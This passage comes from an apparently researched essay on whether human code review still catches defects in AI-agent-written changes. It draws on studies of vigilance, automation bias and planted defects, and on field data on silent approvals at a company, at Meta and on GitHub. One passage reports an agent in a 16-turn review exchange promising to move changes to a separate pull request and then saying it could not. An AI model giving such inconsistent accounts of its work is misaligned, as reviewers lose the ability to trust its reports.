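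So the share she misses has more than quadrupled, while the total she misses has fallen by over 90 percent. If she never rejects a sound change, the percentage of approved changes that are faulty has also fallen, from 6.5 to 0.3. The number of changes would have to grow almost twelvefold for the total missed to return to 35.

The improvement comes from the agents, however. The reviewer reads as much as before but now stops 7 faulty changes instead of 465, so her time is harder to justify unless the remaining faults are serious enough.

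In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people handle 300 emails in a simulated office job, with cyberattacks making up 1, 5 or 20 percent of the emails. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 percent rate. They call this the prevalence paradox, because as automatic filters remove more attacks, the person reading the email becomes more likely to fall for one that gets through.

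### Trust in a reliable machine

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft in four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures.

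In a second set-up, participants who had only to monitor the system detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. So complacency requires both a machine with constant reliability and a competing task. That separates it from the prevalence effect, which occurs in people with a single task and no machine to trust. A developer who reads one agent's pull request while three others are running meets both of Parasuraman and colleagues' conditions. The experiment suggests removing the competing tasks, or at least letting people see that the machine's reliability varies.

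Complacency means failing to look, while people with automation bias may look and still defer to the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they held favourable views of AI. A code reviewer faces a similar difference in effort, since approving takes one click and objecting means writing down what is wrong.

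The evidence for automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Most of the nine used online crowdworkers with no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did something close to their real work, the effect was much weaker or absent. Professional reviewers are experts with a stake, so the bias may be weak in them too. But the survey suggests that crowdworkers may defer because they want to get through many tasks quickly, and a professional on her thirtieth review may also want to finish quickly.

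### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, writing about chemical plants and flight decks, argued that automating the easy parts of an operator's job makes the hard parts harder. In her account, designers automate whatever they can because they think people are unreliable. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not automate, plus the job of checking that the automation works.

One reason is that skill fades without practice, so a once-experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may no longer be able to run it well when it fails. Another is that the operator no longer knows what the process is doing. People who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the current state of the process, but someone who steps in during an emergency has no time for that. Bainbridge also doubts that people can judge the decisions of a computer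 that was given the job because it decides better than they do. Forcing operators to pay attention does little good. Those who have to keep a log, for example, can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Her remedies include automatic alarms, regular practice at manual control and machines that fail obviously. She warns against staging computer failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system. The same objection might apply to planting defects in a reviewer's queue, unless the reviewer knows about the practice.

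Bainbridge's operators could not check a computer's decisions as fast as it made them, and some failures left them only seconds to respond. Code review has less of this time pressure, because a pull request can wait until the next day. The loss of skill seems more worrying, since a developer who only reviews may slowly lose the knowledge that made her a good reviewer. Bainbridge suggests that the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least experience.

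### Programmers who supervise an agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran the most direct test in programming. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

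Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have shown that the balance was not zero. Participants relied on the required check alone in only six cases. In 23 cases they did something generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but they misread it in five of those.

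Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they had caught a defect. Of the 43 confidence ratings they gave after missing one, 34 were 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, which supports Bainbridge's concern about skill. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

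Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This looks like complacency, perhaps because a single success was enough to restore their trust. However, the second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

A more basic problem with the experiment as a test of automation bias is that participants never reviewed a colleague's code, so it can't show whether they would have trusted a person less. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) groups automation bias with authority bias and the halo effect, both of which can also lead reviewers to trust a respected senior engineer's code. One participant did assume that the solution was correct because the checks had passed, which fits the definition of automation bias, but people trusted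 passing tests long before agents wrote the code.

In a smaller study from March 2026, *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues tracked how the attention of four software engineers changed as they used the coding agent Cline to write a script that copies data between Excel files. All four concentrated while they planned the work with the agent. While it was writing and running code, two of them looked away from the laptop, and another made the remark that became the paper's title. At the end they checked the Excel file and largely ignored the code. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could summarise what the first one did.

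Four people are too few to establish a trend, and Catalan and colleagues had no comparison group working without an agent. Forgetting how many functions a script has also matters little if the script works. The study is better evidence of how people ration their attention. Participants checked what was easy to check, and only the engineer who found something wrong with the output went further.

### From radar and X-rays to code

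Unlike radar operators and baggage screeners, code reviewers often don't know what their target will look like, and may have to work out what the program does before they can recognise a defect. They also set their own pace. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes vigilance experiments, in which the signal vanishes, from the reading of medical images, which stay visible until the radiologist moves on. Code also stays visible, so the research on prevalence should apply to it more readily than Mackworth's research on vigilance.

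For code review, both the vigilance decrement and the prevalence effect remain inferences, because the programming experiments above did not vary how long participants kept watch or the share of faulty changes. The closest substitute is Sawyer and Hancock's email study, whose participants read messages at a desk. There is also good evidence that reviewers' expectations affect what they find. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) found that developers asked to focus on security during a review were eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. The request may have lowered their threshold for reporting a problem, but it also directed their attention to security.

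The other causes have more support. White and colleagues measured extra load in people reading code, and Fan and colleagues linked checking to fatigue, but neither showed that defects got through as a result. Dissanayake and colleagues showed that programmers missed defects after the checks had passed, but not that they missed them because they trusted a machine.

### The thirtieth change

To find out why the reviewer missed the fault at 4 p.m., one would ideally replay the day with one thing altered.

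| What to alter | Suspect, if she now catches the fault |
| --- | --- |
| Split the change into small parts and close everything else | Overload |
| Let her rest all afternoon, then show her the change at 4 p.m. | Fatigue |
| Give her an hour of different but equally demanding work just before it | Vigilance decrement |
| Make ten of the earlier 29 changes faulty | Prevalence effect |
| Hide the test results and say that a colleague wrote the code | Automation bias |

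Even these tests overlap, because an afternoon of rest also interrupts the watch, and ten faulty changes would reduce her trust in the agent as well as her belief that faults are rare. By the thirtieth change on the actual day, she had worked longer, watched longer and seen more evidence that the agent could do its job, all of which could have made her more likely to miss a fault.

A reviewer's records might help narrow down why she missed a defect. If she approved the change after six seconds, she didn't read it, so its difficulty can't explain the miss. If she paused at the faulty line and wrote that it was probably fine, she was attending to the right place, and a raised threshold for flagging defects or misplaced trust is more likely. Reading times that shrink every afternoon, even on days with many faulty changes, would suggest fatigue.

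It's also possible that the time of day had little to do with it. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed most of the silent defects after at most five main tasks. Suppose the reviewer misses 50 percent of such defects at nine in the morning and 60 percent at four in the afternoon, and that any defect she would miss at nine she would also miss at four. Then she would have missed five out of six of the four o'clock misses at nine as well.

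## Which defects careful readers miss

The third premise of the argument against human review is that even a rested reviewer who reads every line and takes her time misses many defects. If that is true, adding reviewers and shortening queues to allow more reading time helps much less than it would if careful reading caught nearly everything.

### Formal inspections

The usual benchmark is the formal inspection, which IBM used in the 1970s. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a team of about four people: a moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester. Working alone, each studies the material, checklists and a ranking of the errors found in recent inspections. Then they meet, and one of them talks the others through the logic. The team records errors but doesn't discuss solutions. Sessions last two hours at most, because most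 teams find fewer errors after that.

At the insurer Aetna, inspections of a program with 4,439 statements found 82 percent of its known errors. Unit tests found the other 18 percent, and six months of use revealed no more. In a case from systems programming, inspections found about two-thirds of the errors reported during development.

Both figures combine design inspection with code inspection, so reading the code alone caught a smaller share. They are also percentages of the errors eventually found, so the total excludes any error that stayed hidden through six months of use.

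The process took a lot of reviewers' time. For systems programs, Fagan gives rates of 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. At those rates, a team of four spends about 59 person-hours on 1,000 lines before anyone corrects an error. The Aetna team went four to six times as fast, but even at that pace the code got far more attention than most pull requests do.

### Change size and reading speed

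Most reviewers today read code alone on a screen rather than in a meeting. The best-known figures on this kind of review come from Smart Bear, which sells code review software and studied how 50 developers at Cisco used it. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises the results from 2,500 reviews over ten months. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines when a change exceeded 200 lines or when they read faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. Smart Bear recommends stopping after 60 to 90 minutes, and suspects that anyone who covers more than 1,000 lines an hour isn't looking at the code.

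These limits are much stricter than Crosley's rule of thumb that 100 lines a minute is the boundary between reading and scrolling. At 400 lines an hour, the 50,000-line feature that Three Dots described would take 125 hours to review.

The Cisco data can't show what share of defects reviewers missed, because nobody knew how many there were. If every change contained five defects, whatever its length, and reviewers found all of them, long changes would still show fewer defects per thousand lines. If reviewers also spent about the same time on every change, they would cover long changes faster, and their speed would seem to explain the lower defect rate. According to a critical reading on the blog mikeconley.ca, the study also defined defects broadly, including any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, and the counts came from a random sample of 300 reviews.

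*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) has better data on reading speed. It analyses two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, by developers learning the Personal Software Process, a method in which people log their own time and defects. The developers also recorded defects that surfaced later, so Kemerer and Paulk could estimate the share that each review caught. Slower reviews caught a larger share, even after Kemerer and Paulk accounted for differences in ability. Developers who read at most 200 lines an hour found more than half of the defects in their code. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which uses data from the same kind of course, reports that design reviews caught a similar share, 53 percent, of the defects that arose in the design phase. In both studies, developers reviewed their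 own work, so they knew what it was for but may have repeated the misunderstandings that caused the defects.

### What reviewers comment on

Most of what reviewers find would not make a program fail. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 findings from nine reviews at a software company and 371 from 23 student reviews. They separated functional defects, which can make the program fail, from evolvability defects, which make the code harder to understand or change, such as an uninformative name, a duplicated block or a function in the wrong place. After they removed false alarms, 77 percent of the company's findings and 85 percent of the students' were evolvability defects.

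An earlier study by Siy and Votta, which Mäntylä and Lassenius cite, had similar results. In 130 inspection sessions, 18 percent of findings were functional defects, 60 percent were evolvability defects and 22 percent were false alarms. In 2013, Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird found that developers and managers at Microsoft saw finding defects as the main purpose of review, but that their reviews were less about defects than they expected.

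These proportions don't prove that reviewers are bad at finding functional defects. If a change contains 80 evolvability defects and 20 functional ones, and reviewers find half of each, 80 percent of their findings will concern evolvability. In both groups that Mäntylä and Lassenius studied, programmers had tested the code before the review, so many of the functional defects were already gone. Agents usually run tests before they open a pull request too, which likewise removes many functional defects before review.

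But there is also reason to expect a real difference in detection. A reader can spot a misleading name by looking at it. To see that a loop stops one step too early, she has to run it in her head with the right input, and the code doesn't show which input that is. Social habits may widen the gap. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers found that one of the most common failures of review was "bikeshedding", or arguing about minor issues while more serious ones go unexamined.

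### Experiments with planted defects

When researchers plant defects in code, they can count how many of them reviewers miss. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't reliably more effective. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so reviewers may differ partly in how readily they report a problem.

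*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers of small Java and Python programs with planted problems. Each developer was asked to review some programs unaided and others with help. Unaided, they found a median of 50 percent of the problems. When they started from a ChatGPT review that identified 42 percent of the problems on average, the median was again 50 percent. They kept most of ChatGPT's comments, concentrated on the lines it had mentioned, and found few of the planted problems it had missed.

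The participants in *First Come First Served* reviewed five short files with two planted defects. A comment above one function stated that membership levels 2 to 4 get a 10 percent discount, but the code gave it only to levels above 2. The other defect was a missing instruction that made the program apply two shipping surcharges to British orders instead of one. About half of the 106 participants found each defect, and 30 found neither, although both were visible on the screen.

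In the experiment, the order of the files affected whether reviewers found the discount defect. The same researchers found a similar pattern in 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, where later files received fewer comments. Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) reanalysed their data and put the decline at around 16 percent per file. At that rate, the fifth file gets about half as many comments as the first.

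In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by a language model, half of which were wrong. An assertion is a line of code stating what must be true of a function's result. Participants rejected 49 percent of the wrong assertions and 26 percent of the correct ones, so they could tell the two apart only weakly. They were equally confident in their judgments of both kinds.

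The gap was widest for a function that returns the items two lists share, each listed once. The wrong assertion did not remove duplicates. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion would reject that answer because it required two. Only 10 percent of the participants who saw the wrong assertion noticed the error, while 92 percent of those who saw the correct one accepted it. Across the experiment, participants spent an average of 123 seconds on the wrong assertions they caught and 97 seconds on the wrong ones they accepted.

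These experiments show that competent people routinely miss faults even when the code is short and they have all of it in front of them. The experiments can't establish that careful readers catch about half of all defects, because researchers have a reason to choose defects of medium difficulty. A defect that everyone finds, or that nobody finds, is useless for comparing groups of reviewers.

### A fault outside the changed lines

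Real pull requests have a further difficulty, which the online shop can illustrate. The agent has to add the 10 percent discount code. It edits the function that adds up a basket, `add_up`, so that it subtracts any discount. Then it adds two lines to the checkout:

```
basket.discount = code.percent
charge(customer, basket.total())
```

The first line records the discount and the second charges the customer the basket's total. Both are correct, and so is the edit to `add_up`. But `total` is an older function in a file that the agent did not touch:

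```
def total(self):
    if self.saved is None:
        self.saved = self.add_up()
    return self.saved
```

To save time, `total` adds up the basket once and stores the result. Adding or removing goods clears the stored result, so `total` recalculates it at the next request. This worked while only the goods could affect the price. Entering a discount code also changes the price but doesn't clear the stored result, so `total` can return the old price.

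A customer with 60 euros of goods opens the basket page, which stores a total of 60. She then enters her discount code, but the stored total isn't updated, so she pays 60 euros instead of 54. The tests pass because each one creates a new basket and enters the code before requesting the total.

The reviewer could not find this fault by studying the changed lines alone. She would have to open `total`, which the pull request doesn't display because it didn't change, and then imagine a customer who looks at the basket before entering the code. Someone who knows the program well might remember that it stores totals, but a developer who has let agents write most of it might not.

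The planted-defect experiments mostly leave out faults like this one. *First Come First Served*, for example, used a self-contained change so that participants would need little knowledge of the surrounding program. Detection rates for faults that depend on distant code could therefore be lower than these experiments report. Bugs that get past human reviewers are also harder for AI reviewers to catch. The best AI reviewer in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) caught 80 percent of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64 percent of those found only afterwards.

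### Whether agents' code is harder to review

Most of this evidence concerns code that people wrote. Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that AI-generated code is harder to review. A programmer who doesn't understand an unfamiliar program will usually fail to change it successfully, but a reviewer can approve a change that she wrongly believes she understands. In psychological experiments, people overestimated how well they could explain even everyday devices such as a can opener.

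All of this also applies to reviewing a colleague's code, but the colleague had to understand the program well enough to change it. When an agent makes the change, there may be no person who understands the program that well.

Spinellis also argues that a language model's code looks right even when it's wrong, because the model produces the most probable continuation of a text. People's mistakes, by contrast, have many causes, including haste, overload and confused plans, and a reviewer who thinks differently may notice them.

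That explanation is incomplete for current agents, which run their code and revise it when tests fail. But a similar conclusion still follows, because testing removes the faults that show up easily, whoever wrote the code, and leaves those that look like correct behaviour.

*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) provides some support for the claim about plausibility. It examined 191 bugs in code by a DeepSeek model and 203 in code by Anthropic's Opus. The code mostly followed the request but did something slightly different from what the user intended. For instance, it might drop records that the user expected to keep, or return a default value instead of reporting an error. Over 80 percent of the bugs would have been visible in a plain-language description of what the code did, so such faults may be easier to spot there than in the code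 itself.

None of this shows that reviewers miss a larger share of agents' defects than of people's. To test that, researchers would have to collect real defects from agents and people, match them for type and severity, hide who wrote the code, and compare how many of each the reviewers caught. The experiments so far have mostly varied what reviewers believe about the author.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Only some participants saw the label on any given passage. Participants looked longer at labelled passages. The label added 15 seconds (60 percent) on one 25-line passage but made little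 difference on very short ones.

But the length of their eye movements did not change. Short movements indicate line-by-line reading and long ones indicate skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time without reading more thoroughly. Participants may have spent some of the extra time on the prompt, since 14 of them used it in their review and several kept looking back and forth between it and the code. The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues did not measure whether participants found them, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped.

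There are also signs that people distrust AI-written code. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 111 master's students and 14 professionals chose between two fixes for each of four vulnerabilities. The researchers then falsely told them that a person had written one of the two. Some switched to the supposedly human fix, though most ignored the information. Such distrust could offset automation bias, but it won't help reviewers catch defects unless it leads them to check the right things.

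Agents can also write explanations of their changes, which may help or mislead reviewers. In about 15 percent of the Cisco reviews, the author had annotated the code for the reviewers, who then found hardly any defects. Smart Bear considered whether authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or whether the notes had lulled reviewers into checking only what the author mentioned. After reading 300 of these reviews, it favoured the first possibility, because reviewers often argued with the notes. In Kaufman and Murali's study, though, explanations did not make participants more accurate overall. When an explanation left out one of an assertion's conditions, participants were less accurate than with a complete explanation, and more confident than with no explanation.

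AI-assisted code may also contain more defects to begin with. CodeRabbit's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?* compares AI-assisted and human pull requests from 470 GitHub repositories and reports 1.7 times as many bugs in the AI-assisted ones, including 75 percent more logic and correctness errors. It also reports three times as many readability problems, which would make the bugs harder to spot. The article is a sponsored post, and CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells AI code review.

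Independent results are mixed. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) found more high-risk security vulnerabilities in code from three language models than in human code, although the AI code was generally simpler. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), automatic checkers flagged more problems in human-written Python than in ChatGPT's, and more still in code from the Qwen model. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs to the changes that introduced them and did not find that agents' pull requests carried a higher risk, but this method counts only bugs that someone has noticed and fixed.

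People already miss a large share of the faults in human code, so the premise would fail only if agents' code were considerably easier to review.

### Other reasons to review

Code review has purposes besides finding defects. Houck argues that it is also how teams share knowledge, build collective ownership of the code, and show junior engineers how experienced developers think. Comments about names and structure are valuable too. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment comparing two systems with the same functionality, in which adding features took 28 percent longer and fixing errors took 36 percent longer in the more poorly structured system. A team that judged review only by the defects it stopped could drop it and lose these other benefits.

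This is a good objection to abolishing review, but it doesn't make review better at catching defects. Some of the benefits also change when the author is an agent. A thoughtful comment may improve a junior colleague's code for years, but an agent may repeat the mistake unless somebody adds the lesson to its instructions. The reviewer's own learning matters more than before, since she may be the only person who ever reads the code.

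She could learn much of this without approving every change before it enters the main program. She might learn more from spending an hour a week reading the most important parts of the code, or having an agent explain them, than from thirty hurried approvals. That hour might also help her remember that the shop's program stores its totals.

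## Approval without examination in companies and open-source projects

The last premise of the argument against human review is that organisations approve unread work rather than stop. This premise has far more field data than the others because code-hosting sites record who approved each change, when, and with what comments, though not whether anyone read the change.

### Silent approval and justified trust

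A human reviewer gives a silent approval by approving a pull request without writing a comment. This isn't necessarily careless, because the reviewer may have read every line and found nothing to object to, or may have had a good reason not to read the change.

Suppose that agents send the online shop's developer two pull requests. One corrects a spelling mistake on the returns page, and the other changes how the program retries a failed card payment. Reading a change is worth her time if

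*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the change is faulty, *q* the chance that she would catch the fault by reading, *L* the loss if the fault gets through, and *c* the cost of reading. Say that she catches half of all faults. If one spelling correction in 500 contains a fault that costs the shop 50 euros, reading saves 5 cents on average and costs a few euros of her time. If one payment change in 20 contains a fault that costs 10,000 euros, reading saves 250 euros, and half an hour of her time costs perhaps 40.

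So approving the spelling correction unread is justified trust, unlike approving the payment change unread. If she clicks "approve" on both and writes nothing, the two approvals look identical in the records. Justified trust also requires some basis for the estimate of *p*. Unless someone checks a sample of the unread changes, she won't find out when *p* has gone up.

Permission prompts raise the same difficulty. Many coding agents ask the developer before they run a command or edit a file. If one request in 200 is dangerous, a developer who reads every request and refuses only the dangerous ones accepts 99.5 percent, while a developer who never looks accepts 100 percent. A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. The share of dangerous requests that people refuse would be a more useful measure.

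### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one mid-sized company that makes customer-support software for other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code without limiting their use. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

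The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90 percent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes. He and colleagues attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for all developers at once, and the data can't show how much of it was due to AI. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

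Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share approved without a comment stayed at around half. The share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

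The shares make it look as though reviewers were commenting less, but the numbers of changes behind them tell a different story. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were 310 at the end:

| Pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent human approval | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

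Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, roughly in line with the growth in their number. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment doubled. Her steady rate of commenting looks like a limit on review capacity. The company merged most of the extra changes with a silent approval or no human review, whereas a reviewer who refused to hurry would have built up a queue.

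However, a comment is only a rough sign of examination. Most review comments concern things like names and structure, and if an AI reviewer has already made those points, a person has less to add. Some reviewers who approved changes without comment in 2026 may therefore have read as much as those who left comments in 2024.

Reviewers were no more lenient with AI-written changes than with others. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those with the AI label were as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer from first review to merge. If automation bias were the main cause of the thinner review, AI-written changes should have received less attention than the rest. It seems more likely that reviewers had less time for each change, whoever wrote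 it.

The delays support the premise more directly. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from start to finish, and this threshold later fell. For pull requests with a commented human review, the threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase. So careful review did not return to its earlier speed. The company became faster by sending fewer changes through careful review, and late in the period it began to approve some changes automatically.

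This is one unusual company, with a generous AI budget, many new repositories and a public target for merged pull requests. The chief technology officer had asked everyone to double the number merged, so a reviewer who delayed a colleague's change made the target harder to reach.

### What reverts and follow-up fixes can show

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly at the company. If thinner review had let through a lot of obviously broken code, developers would have had to undo more of it. He and colleagues also checked what developers did in the 7 and 14 days after merging an AI-written change. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but don't rule out that quality suffered.

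Both measures depend on somebody noticing the defect. At the online shop, customers who wrongly get free delivery won't complain, and the owner may not notice the missing fees for months. When she does, a developer will probably correct the rule in a new pull request instead of removing the whole discount feature, so there will be no revert. The correction won't count as a follow-up fix because it comes long after the fourteenth day and may be made by a different developer.

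He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while pull requests per developer rose 1.8 times, so the number of reverts went up even though reverts per pull request fell. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times. The researchers can't tell whether agents introduced more bugs or made it easier to clear a backlog of old ones.

Reverts may have held steady because human review had never stopped many of the defects that lead to them. If reviewers mostly improve readability, then halving the share of reviews with comments might have little effect on reverts but make the code much harder to change two years later, which neither measure would detect.

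### Meta's backlog

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), written by Meta's own engineers, reports that the average change merged by a person contained 105.9 percent more significant lines of code than a year earlier. Each developer submitted 51 percent more changes per month, and coding agents accounted for over 80 percent of that increase. If the two averages describe the same changes, each developer was submitting about 3.1 times as many lines per month.

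The share of changes at Meta reviewed within 24 hours was falling, although Adams and colleagues don't give the numbers. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. So, at least for a time, Meta let the queue grow, which the premise says organisations don't do.

Its remedy was a system called RADAR, which picks out changes that look low-risk, has an AI reviewer check most of them, and merges those that pass, without waiting for a person. By the time of the paper, it had merged 331,720 changes. Developers reverted changes that went through RADAR at a third of the rate of other changes, and those changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Since RADAR accepts only changes that look safe, its rates should be lower even if human review were very valuable. However, experts examined the incidents by hand and, according to an awkwardly worded footnote, seem to have concluded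 that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

Merging a change with RADAR differs from approving it silently, even if nobody reads it in either case, because Meta decided in advance which kinds of change could go unread and its engineers can track how those changes turn out. After a silent approval, the records list a reviewer who may not have read the change.

### Open-source projects

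Maintainers of open-source projects also have more to review. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 percent of respondents said that more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. A quarter called low-effort AI-generated pull requests from newcomers a major problem.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had submitted to popular GitHub repositories. They found no recorded review for 61 percent, review by AI agents alone for 23 percent, and visible human participation in the remaining 16 percent. But they counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, so the 61 percent includes an unknown number that maintainers approved without comment, presumably in some cases after reading the code.

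The figure also reflects which repositories agents work in. In repositories where the data contained pull requests from both agents and people, 71 percent of agents' pull requests had a recorded review, compared with 65 percent of people's. Human participation was almost the same, at 30 percent for agents' pull requests and 31 percent for people's. In the other repositories, 74 percent of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. In some of these, one person may direct the agents and merge the results, with no colleague to comment.

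So the 61 percent doesn't show that maintainers approve agents' code without examining it while scrutinising people's. But about 26 percent of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2 percent on people's pull requests. Counting human comments therefore overstates how much evaluation agents' code receives.

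Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers only merged changes and checks only whether a person reviewed them on GitHub. Of 230 agent-written pull requests merged in May and early June 2026, 44.3 percent had no human reviewer. The share ranged from 12.5 percent for Cursor to 66.7 percent for Claude Code, but these differences are unreliable because the 230 pull requests are split among six agents. Half of the Codex changes were merged within 11 minutes, which is long enough to read a few lines, and the developer may have watched the agent write them.

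Results differ in other samples of public GitHub data. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests got fewer reviews and less discussion than people's, and that maintainers merged them several times faster, but it warns that such trends are unstable. Cynthia (2026) found that occasional contributors were more likely than a project's core developers to merge agents' changes without running the automated checks.

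When people do comment on an agent's code, the conversation tends to be longer. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 278,790 review conversations about specific lines of code in 300 GitHub projects and found that human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds of comments on agents' code than on people's. Not all of these rounds were productive. In one 16-turn exchange, an agent said it would move some changes to a separate pull request, then said it couldn't create one.

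In conversations about agents' code, 17.5 percent led to a related change straight after the person's opening comments, compared with 47.6 percent for people's code. In two-thirds of the conversations about agents' code, the agent replied at that point and the conversation continued, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that agents ignore their reviewers. Zhong and colleagues also recorded "no change" whenever the project rejected the whole pull request, which may be what the reviewer wanted.

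### Reviewers who approve more over time

If silent approvals become more common as reviewers gain experience with agents, the cause could be growing complacency or well-earned trust. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which by following 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub during seven months of 2025.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
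| --- | --- | --- |
| Approvals | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requests for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the same repositories, the approval rate for pull requests written by people fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, so these reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' changes did not get smaller either. The median time before a review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of a reviewer's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second, probably because changes spent longer in the queue.

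Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation: reviewers stopped looking closely after many good experiences. They argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more changes but still inspect them as thoroughly as before. These reviewers instead wrote fewer comments.

It's not clear why justified trust should have that effect. If a reviewer has good evidence that *p* has fallen, reading every change closely is no longer worth the effort. Better code also gives her less to comment on, so approvals would rise and comments would fall even if she read every line.

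A better argument for habituation is that a reviewer's experience predicted approval, while the calendar date hardly did. If the agents had just improved with each new model, the date should have mattered. But people also learn to give agents clearer tasks and better instructions, which would improve the code they review as they gain experience. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly, and without such a measure the two explanations are very hard to separate.

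### Firms where reviewers push back

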